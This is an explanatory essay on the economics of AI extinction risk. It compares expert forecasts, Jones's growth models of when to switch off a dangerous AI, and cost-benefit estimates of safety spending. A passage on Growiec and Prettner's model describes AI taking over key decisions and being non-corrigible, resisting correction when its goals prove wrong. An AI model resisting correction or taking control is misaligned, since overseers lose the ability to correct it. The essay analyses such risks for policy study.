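When economists discuss the risks of AI among themselves, they often mean economic risks that are serious but much more familiar than extinction. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls leading economists, and in 2025 it asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon's September column for the Clark Center Forum, opens with p(doom) but soon moves on to overvalued shares, circular financing and the concentration of investment. The largest technology companies look set to invest about $800 billion this year, and Weldon worries that the boom has become a risk to the whole economy.

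### Whether the growth and catastrophe forecasts are consistent

The LEAP panel provides the best comparison because it answered both sets of questions. In February 2026, 231 of its experts completed a short version of the growth survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s as 3.0 percent a year, with a 10th percentile of 0.9 percent. Three months later, the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent.

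To test whether these answers conflict, suppose that every such catastrophe means human extinction, which is the worst case. Suppose also that growth without extinction follows a bell curve with the panel's median and 10th percentile. Adding a chance of extinction by 2050, recorded as −100 percent, changes the two figures as follows:

| Chance of extinction by 2050 | 10th percentile of growth | Median growth |
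|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 9% | −0.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | −100% | 2.8% |

A 2 percent risk of catastrophe lowers the 10th percentile of forecast growth by 0.2 percentage points. The experts' answers varied far more than that, and the middle half gave 10th percentiles between −0.3 and 1.9 percent. Under rapid progress, the panel's 5 percent risk would lower the 10th percentile from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, which is also well within the range of answers. A respondent could therefore give the panel's typical answers on both growth and catastrophe without contradiction.

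A catastrophe that left survivors might not lower the growth forecast. If AI killed a tenth of humanity in 2035, the economy could be growing normally, or rebuilding quickly, by the late 2040s.

The 10th percentile can show whether a forecaster sees at least a 10 percent risk of economic activity ending, since anyone who does should enter −100. Among the AI experts in Karger and Kuusela's sample, about three quarters put their 10th percentile for the late 2040s at zero or higher, and about three quarters put it at 1.0 percent or higher when they assumed rapid progress. If they followed the instructions, these experts thought the chance of economic activity ending by 2050 was below 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate would require an entry of −100, so his view was probably a minority one in this group. But some respondents may have ignored the instructions, as the economist who wrote of zero growth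 seems to have done.

The panel's catastrophe forecasts are also consistent with its views on AI progress. In February, the median expert gave slow progress a 24 percent chance, moderate progress 50 percent and rapid progress 20 percent. The panel put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent under slow progress, 5 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent overall by 2050. Together, these figures imply a risk of between 1 and 2 percent under moderate progress, which is plausible. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

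### Why the probabilities are unreliable

Hubinger's 10 percent is further from the LEAP experts' 2 percent than it looks, because his figure is for extinction and his deadline is earlier. The LEAP figure is for AI killing a tenth of humanity, and extinction must be less likely because it is only one of the ways that could happen. The LEAP definition leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, which is a separate question in AIRO. It could also miss a population decline that took decades, because the deaths must occur within five years.

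The choice of horizon affects how alarming a forecast sounds. The LEAP experts' 0.3 percent by 2030 seems negligible next to their 5 percent by 2100, but both imply an average risk of between 0.06 and 0.07 percent a year. Their forecasts imply 0.09 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, so the experts see a fairly steady danger. The AI models' forecasts imply a risk that is highest in the middle period, at about 0.1 percent a year until 2030, nearly 0.3 percent from then until 2050, and half that afterward. Someone who saw only the 2030 figures would conclude that the experts and the models roughly agree.

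The people who answer are also unusual. Karger, Kuusela and their coauthors contacted 4,866 experts, and about one in forty were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent but could not adjust for how much respondents worried about AI. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, twice the figure in the other survey, perhaps partly because they answered later.

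Selection is even stronger among AI company staff who announce a p(doom) in public. People who fear AI may choose to work on making it safe, which would raise safety researchers' estimates whatever the true risk. The Clark Center Forum column mentions a cynical explanation, that AI companies may want to exaggerate how powerful their technology is before selling shares. That might explain a company's statements better than an individual researcher's, and neither explanation shows that the estimates are wrong.

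The questionnaire displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers suspect that respondents relied on them too much when forecasting growth. There is no comparable history of AI catastrophes, so forecasters have to start from arguments or analogies, and their answers vary more widely.

The deepest problem is that there are no past cases to check anyone's accuracy against. Harford notes that Tetlock's usual method of setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die. Forecasters would learn little from waiting even if everyone survived. The probability of survival to 2050 is 98 percent if the risk is 2 percent and 90 percent if the risk is 10 percent, so survival would shift the odds toward the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.09.

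AI forecasters have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that AI forecasts deserve some trust because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. But the test can score only questions with known answers, and none of those can have been about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The four models also come from two companies and have probably learned from many of the same texts, so their median does not combine four independent forecasts.

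### The case for asking anyway

Forecasters can be tested on smaller and more frequent harms, as Harford acknowledges. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which totaled nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Official figures will soon show which forecasters were closer. Forecasting cybercrime losses accurately is weak evidence that someone can forecast mass death accurately, but it is better than no track record.

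Comparisons between scenarios may also be more reliable than the probabilities. A forecaster who is too gloomy about every scenario could still be right that rapid progress is several times as dangerous as slow progress. People can also find out what they disagree about when a probability has a threshold and a deadline. Hinton's 10 percent could be compatible with the LEAP experts' 2 percent or imply a far higher risk, depending on what he meant by doom and when he expected it.

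Asking about catastrophe could also change how researchers interpret answers about growth. Karger, Kuusela and their coauthors asked about six policies, including a federal "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI. Economists expected it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, more than any other policy, and 56 percent supported it. The researchers asked how the project would affect growth and labor force participation, but not the risk of catastrophe. Their results cannot show whether supporters thought the extra growth was worth a higher risk or had not considered the risk.

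## Growth models that include the chance of extinction

Whether faster growth is worth a higher risk of extinction depends on how likely extinction is and how much people value being richer. A growth model can treat these two factors separately. Most later work builds on the model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which Jones circulated in 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the model, a social planner tries to maximize everyone's well-being and can switch a powerful AI on or off for the whole world.

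### When to switch the AI off

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year carries a hazard δ of human extinction. The planner chooses only T, the number of years to run it. Jones simplifies the problem by having all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so that a longer run is simply a larger gamble. Survivors then enjoy the same consumption forever. With N people, consumption of c₀ today and a discount rate of ρ, the planner maximizes

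Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of survival, and the rest is what survival is worth. N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

Running the AI a little longer puts a fraction δ of all future well-being at risk, which costs δ × u(c) per person. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × u′(c) × c, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the cost equals the gain:

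v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this ratio at six for the United States today. It rises as people grow richer, so the gamble gets worse the longer the AI runs.

In Jones's baseline, consumption grows 10 percent a year while the AI runs, and the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year. The planner therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life, v(c), is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, at 55 times today's consumption. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 33 percent.

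When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, after only four and a half years.

| Risk aversion coefficient γ | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The two planners start from the same value of life and face the same danger, but they expect different gains from wealth. Under log utility, well-being has no upper limit, so there is always a reason to continue developing AI. With γ at 2, people already have six sevenths of the highest possible well-being, so more wealth would add little to justify the risk.

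If the hazard is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. With 10 percent growth and log utility, the planner goes from running the AI for decades to never running it as the hazard rises from 1 percent to 1.7 percent, and nobody can estimate the hazard that precisely.

The total risk that a planner accepts depends only on the ratio g/δ, and it varies less when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 it never exceeds about 5.4 percent, and with γ at 3 it stays below 3 percent. Under log utility it ranges from zero to 63 percent, and it is highest when the yearly hazard is tiny, because the planner then lets the AI run for centuries. Treating the LEAP experts' 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress as a chance of extinction gives a hazard of about 0.21 percent a year. At that hazard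 and 10 percent growth, a planner with log utility would run the AI for more than 400 years, accepting a 58 percent chance of extinction in the hope of making people about a billion billion times richer. A planner with γ at 2 would stop after 19 years, after accepting a 4 percent risk.

### Infinite growth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-off risk. The planner either adopts the AI forever or never does, and adopting it carries a chance of killing everyone immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile, both for growth of 10 percent and for a singularity, here meaning that consumption becomes infinite at once. In some versions the AI also halves the death rate, which raises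 life expectancy to 200 years.

| Highest tolerable one-off risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption is barely worth more than growth of 10 percent a year. The limit of 7.1 percent is half the one-in-seven limit for someone who would otherwise have today's consumption forever, because ordinary growth of 2 percent would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of what the singularity would add. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good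 as a singularity". That is nearly true when γ is 2 or 3, but not near log utility, where infinite consumption raises the limit from 35 to 93 percent.

If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would take any risk short of certain extinction to reach infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and counts it in favor of a γ above 1. He is choosing γ partly for the advice it leads to, which is reasonable for an ethical judgment but gives no evidence about how people value wealth.

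The low limits also depend on a fixed ceiling on utility. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that a person with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and machines that did not exist then. New products may therefore raise the ceiling, and an AI that speeds up invention would presumably raise it faster. With γ at 2, if infinite consumption came with a rise in the ceiling from 7 to 10, the tolerable risk would increase from 7 percent to 35 percent.

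Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate raises the limit from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ at 2, and would justify a risk of 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last, whereas each extra dollar is worth less. With Jones's discount rate of 1 percent, halving the death rate raises the discounted length of a life from 50 to 67 years, and a 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years exactly cancels the gain.

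A life expectancy of 200 years is a strong assumption, and the model also assumes that only the dangerous AI can provide it. If safer, more specialized AI could deliver half of the medical progress, the planner would have less reason to gamble. The risk of extinction also may not be comparable to an ordinary risk of death. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish the two because people can hedge against their own deaths by having children but cannot hedge against extinction that way. Someone who cares about descendants might accept a higher personal risk of dying than risk of extinction, and would then want a limit on extinction risk below Jones's 29 percent.

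### Four steps to extinction

Jones treats extinction as a single event with a single probability. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, which appeared in the journal *Economic Modelling* in 2026, Growiec and Prettner divide the path to it into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions from people with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, the AI may still turn out to be non-corrigible, with probability p₄, meaning that it resists correction when its goals later prove to be wrong. Either kind of failure ends in extinction or in a permanent loss of human control:

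p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growth differs among the branches that avoid doom. Without transformative AI, it continues much as before. If transformative AI arrives but people keep control, growth is faster, though slow human decisions limit it. Only a takeover by an AI that is both well-intentioned and correctable leads to what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia. The economy then grows as fast as people and machines can build computers and robots, perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year.

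The rest of the analysis depends on the strong claim that people can't have growth of 30 percent without handing over control to AI. If they could, they would have no reason to accept the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition would push companies and governments to hand over decisions anyway, since those that kept people involved would fall behind.

They also describe several ways a takeover could go wrong even if the AI were not hostile. The AI might pursue a goal in which people play no role. It might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. The side effects of rapid growth might build up unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the world without it.

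Setting all four probabilities at 50 percent gives a p(doom) of 19 percent. Setting them at 100, 30, 30 and 50 percent gives 20 percent, but transformative AI is then certain to arrive, whereas in the first case it has only a 50 percent chance. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore expect very different economies. Growiec and Prettner call their values for the four steps rough guesses and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet asked experts for them. They ask how high p(doom) could be before the planner would refuse the AI, and how much the planner would pay to reduce it to zero, but they do not forecast it.

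### The 0.28 percent limit

To compare futures, Growiec and Prettner add up the discounted utility of consumption over time:

Welfare = sum over all t of e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)), where u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

M(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive at time t, and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Utility is zero at that minimum, the same as for death. The preferred case sets γ at 1.5, the discount rate at 3 percent, and growth at 30 percent a year after a takeover and 1.75 percent without one. In that case the planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. The planner should accept certain extinction at a later date only if that date is at least 196 years away.

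These limits are far stricter than Jones's, even though γ is lower and growth is faster than in his cautious cases. The difference comes almost entirely from the value placed on being alive. Jones sets this value separately, to match what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, it follows from γ and from how far people are above subsistence. Their published limits imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. At US consumption of $56,000 per person, subsistence would cost about $1.20 a year.

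Under log utility this hardly matters, because a year of life is worth 11 years of consumption. But a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ is 2. The last column of the table keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of six years of consumption for a year of life.

| γ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Their highest tolerable risk | Highest tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
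|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | About 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | About 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Replacing one assumption raises the headline limit from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure assumes that people would give up 430 years' worth of income for one more year of life, whereas evidence from wages and safety regulation suggests a number closer to six. People may care more about the survival of humanity than that evidence suggests, but Growiec and Prettner do not use this argument to justify 430, which appears to be a by-product of their choice of units. The correction does not change their qualitative result that a γ above 1 makes the planner much more cautious than log utility does.

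### Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption

Growiec and Prettner's second headline figure is the planner's willingness to pay to remove the danger from AI. If nobody can stop the AI and it brings a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, they calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever.

The calculation uses log utility, because with a higher γ the planner would either refuse the AI or give up nearly everything. A 10 percent risk of extinction lowers expected utility by a tenth. The discounted average of log consumption in cornucopia is 20.8, of which 10.8 comes from today's consumption and 10 from growth of 30 percent a year. A tenth of that is 2.08, and lowering log consumption by 2.08 means dividing consumption by eight, which leaves 12.5 percent.

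Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy that grows by 30 percent a year becomes eight times larger in seven years. The sacrifice amounts to delaying abundance by seven years. If the AI raised growth only to 5 percent, the planner would give up 71 percent, or about 54 percent if Jones's value of life were also used. This result is therefore much less sensitive to the assumptions than the 0.28 percent limit, though it still assumes that the planner can eliminate the risk entirely by giving up consumption. Jones's 2025 paper on spending examines how much safety research can actually reduce the risk.

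Even when the risk is only a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years, a planner would give up 25 percent of consumption in the case with 30 percent growth. Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with current spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of world output, and conclude that society spends far too little.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

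In Jones's first model, consumption stops growing as soon as the planner switches off the AI, which makes the AI look better than it should. Houlden adds growth of 2 percent a year without AI and lets the danger arrive gradually. With nearly log utility, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the accepted risk falls from 31 to 14 percent. A more patient planner is more cautious, and one with a discount rate of 1 percent would never run the AI. With γ at 2, the planner would refuse it at any discount rate below 7 percent.

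Jones's second model partly addresses this objection. It includes ordinary growth of 2 percent, and with γ at 2 the planner still accepts a one-off risk of up to 4.9 percent. The two results are compatible because taking a single risk in return for permanent fast growth is better for the planner than taking a new 1 percent risk every year. Houlden also finds that ordinary growth makes less difference if AI raises growth to 30 percent.

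A real planner could also pause to make the AI safer, an option Jones acknowledges is missing from both his models. He replies that delay may well be best at first, but that at some point further work may no longer lower the risk, and the planner will then face the choice in his models. This defends the limits as a rule for the final decision, but gives little help to someone deciding whether that moment has come.

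Houlden tests a six-month pause, after which the yearly risk of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, and assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The gain is then up to 3.3 percent of the discounted value of the future. Otherwise the pause does harm because it delays growth.

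Surprisingly, the cautious planners gain nothing from the pause. They would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so safety work has less danger to remove. The calculation also assumes that we know how much six months will improve safety, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Jones assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no danger of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that if any dangerous technology already exists, halting progress is risky too. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Up to some rate of growth, there may be no conflict between wealth and survival. How far this applies to AI depends on whether AI would remove more danger than it creates.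 Growiec and Prettner think it would not, because they estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the other risks AI might reduce.

### Future generations

In Jones's model, caring more about future generations, who would never live if humanity went extinct, lowers the tolerable risk only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. In that case, reducing the discount rate lowers the tolerable risk of a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, and the risk approaches zero as discounting disappears.

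If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and with very little discounting the extra people eventually account for most of the total well-being. He also tries a version in which the number of births each year is constant and lives become twice as long. With no discounting, a planner who maximizes total well-being would then accept a 50 percent risk.

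Growiec and Prettner report that a more patient planner would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this for log utility, where the highest tolerable risk rises from 45 to 69 percent when the discount rate falls from 3 to 1 percent. But with γ at 1.5, their preferred value, the same change lowers it from 0.28 to 0.22 percent. The effect differs because growth can raise well-being without limit under log utility but not when γ is 1.5.

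The risk the planner accepts depends just as much on the value of additional people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, harsimony (2024) supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If each additional person counts fully, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk of extinction. If the value of population rises only with its logarithm, the limit is 36 percent, and with more strongly diminishing returns it is 8 percent. The last two rules make the planner risk-averse about the number of people, as γ does for consumption.

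Leaving out future generations does not make the planner cautious either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Because all of these people will eventually die of something, he compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". As in Jones's model, the result depends on AI prolonging life.

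### Whose preferences decide

Most of the estimates of γ that Growiec and Prettner cite for individuals are above 1, but economists derive them from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance. Whether utility has a ceiling matters at 50 or 1,000 times today's consumption, levels at which nobody has ever made a choice. The standard utility function also uses γ to represent both the dislike of risk and the dislike of uneven consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that neither attitude need match people's willingness to gamble with humanity's survival.

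The risk people would accept also depends on their income. Suppose γ is 2 and the AI brings 10 percent growth with a 2 percent annual risk of extinction. A person with average US consumption would never switch it on. Someone with half that consumption, who values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, would run it for more than five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. According to SIEPR, Jones concludes that poorer countries may be more willing to take such risks, and he worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. An earlier model, Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors would accept even more.

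Two people can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree about whether to build it. With a one-off extinction risk of 10 percent, growth of 10 percent a year and no medical benefits, Jones's planner with near-log utility goes ahead, while the planner with γ at 2 refuses. Better evidence about the risk would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 4.9 percent, where both would go ahead, or above 35 percent, where both would refuse. That evidence has to come from outside the models, because the probability of extinction is one of their inputs.

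## Cost-benefit estimates of what safety is worth

Planners in growth models decide whether to build a dangerous AI. If companies build it anyway, governments must decide how much to spend on making it safer. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of lowering the risk with the value of the lives saved. In the 2025 paper on spending, Jones concludes that the United States should usually spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, even if it places no value on future generations.

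### From Covid to 5 percent of GDP

Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population. Many AI researchers think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. The analogy is loose, as Jones admits, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. Jones and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of people.

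The value of a statistical life is a firmer basis for these estimates. At $10 million per life, Jones values entirely removing a 1 percent risk of death at a one-time $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of annual GDP per person (about $85,000), which Jones rounds down to 5 percent. Spread over ten years, it is about 12 percent. These figures are upper limits, because safety spending may remove only part of the risk.

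### How spending lowers the risk

In the model, one person stands for everyone. For a period of T years, ten in the baseline, this person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person maximizes

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c = y − x

V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β discounts it to the present. The best amount of spending satisfies

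u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving.

Jones then needs a formula for how money affects risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a full year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. These values are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely.

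With γ at 2, optimal spending in the model's baseline is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

### Ten years of cost

That answer is inconsistent with the paper's own value of life. Ten years of spending at 15.8 percent of GDP would cost each person about $134,000, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point would be worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth only $50,000.

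The discrepancy comes from a mismatch of units in the working paper. Spending lowers the risk throughout the ten years, but the equation counts only one year of lost consumption, because it measures the value of life in years of consumption and the cost in ten-year periods. Once the equation includes all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, since the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The last column of the table makes only this correction.

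| Case | Optimal spending in Jones, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Optimal spending with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0 |
| One fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0 |
| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0 |
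| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 0 |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 0 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 0 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 0 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% | 4.9% |

After the correction, safety spending can still be worthwhile, but only with a higher risk, more effective spending or some concern for future people. With the other values at baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The LEAP experts' estimate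 of a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 is just below the threshold, even if every such catastrophe means extinction.

In the working paper, it is best to spend nothing on safety if ξ × T × W is below 1. W is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP, and ξ is the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so Jones finds that spending nothing is best only in extreme cases, such as an initial risk of 0.1 percent or safety work a fifth as effective. Counting the cost of every year removes T from the rule and lowers the baseline product to 0.3, which is below 1.

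To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk anywhere between zero and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. If every year's cost were counted, optimal spending would be zero in more than four fifths of the first set of runs and roughly half of the second.

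### What safety spending can achieve

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. If the lives of 330 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the spending would pay for itself by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 to 0.97 percent. The baseline formula gives a reduction of only 0.012 points, so safety work would have to be two and a half times as productive as Jones assumes. That is well within the uncertainty because, as Gan pointed out, nobody has measured how productive safety work is.

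Estimates of actual spending are rough, but all are far below $100 billion. Growiec and Prettner put it close to zero as a share of world output. One US National Science Foundation grant program for AI safety research was worth $20 million in 2023. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a pseudonymous post (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), claims that spending is more than three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000) below a target of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. That would put current spending below $1.5 billion, or below $290 million if measured against the low end of the target. The target comes from Jones's paper, so the size of the shortfall depends on the same mistaken units, but the comparison with the $800 billion that the largest technology companies look set to invest this year does not.

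Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's about a much smaller budget. They consider catastrophes from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war that kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent in the next decade. The average American would then have a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

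They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the transportation department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7 percent a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion, which is more than the package would cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth more than the cost. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

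On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion package would lower it by at least 0.1 points, which is 20 times as much, from a total risk about twice as large. Their figure is a judgment, which they defend by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

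Of the $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemize, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemic defenses. The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting unprecedented events. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The same argument can't yet be made for AI, which has not caused a comparable disaster. But at the prices Shulman and Thornley use, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

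### From small personal risks to a shared one

Both estimates take a value of life drawn from small personal risks and apply it to a disaster that could kill everyone. Those personal risks are often around 1 in 10,000, according to Shulman and Thornley.

Multiplying the risk of death by the value of life gives a fair approximation of what people would give up to remove risks of a few percent, but a poor one for the higher estimates of p(doom). Take a person with γ at 2, 40 years left and a life worth 180 years of consumption, as in the 2025 paper. Multiplication implies that this person would give up 4.5 percent of consumption for the rest of their life to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate death. Each further sacrifice hurts more than the last, but allowing for this lowers the figure only to 4.3 percent. For a 10 percent risk, it lowers the figure from 45 to 31 percent, and for a 50 percent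 risk, from an impossible 225 percent to 69 percent.

The fact that everyone would die together is harder to price. Wage data show what people will accept for a risk to themselves, in a world where their children, friends and country carry on. They don't show what people would pay to keep humanity in existence. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman suggests that the conventional figure, 100 years of consumption per person, "may be much too small" for pricing the loss of civilization. He also tries 1,000 years in his model, and regards both figures as crude.

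A smaller adjustment would reflect how people die. US and British officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley think the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

Because the danger is shared, a country that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will reject some safety measures that are worthwhile for the world. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, a program that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but a good investment for a group of countries that split the bill.

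Some philosophers would go much further and count the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this view would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose voters' support. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much, at a price that people alive today have reason to pay.

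### The dismal theorem

The loss in the estimates so far has been large but finite. Weitzman showed that under some conditions the expected loss has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. He called this result the dismal theorem.

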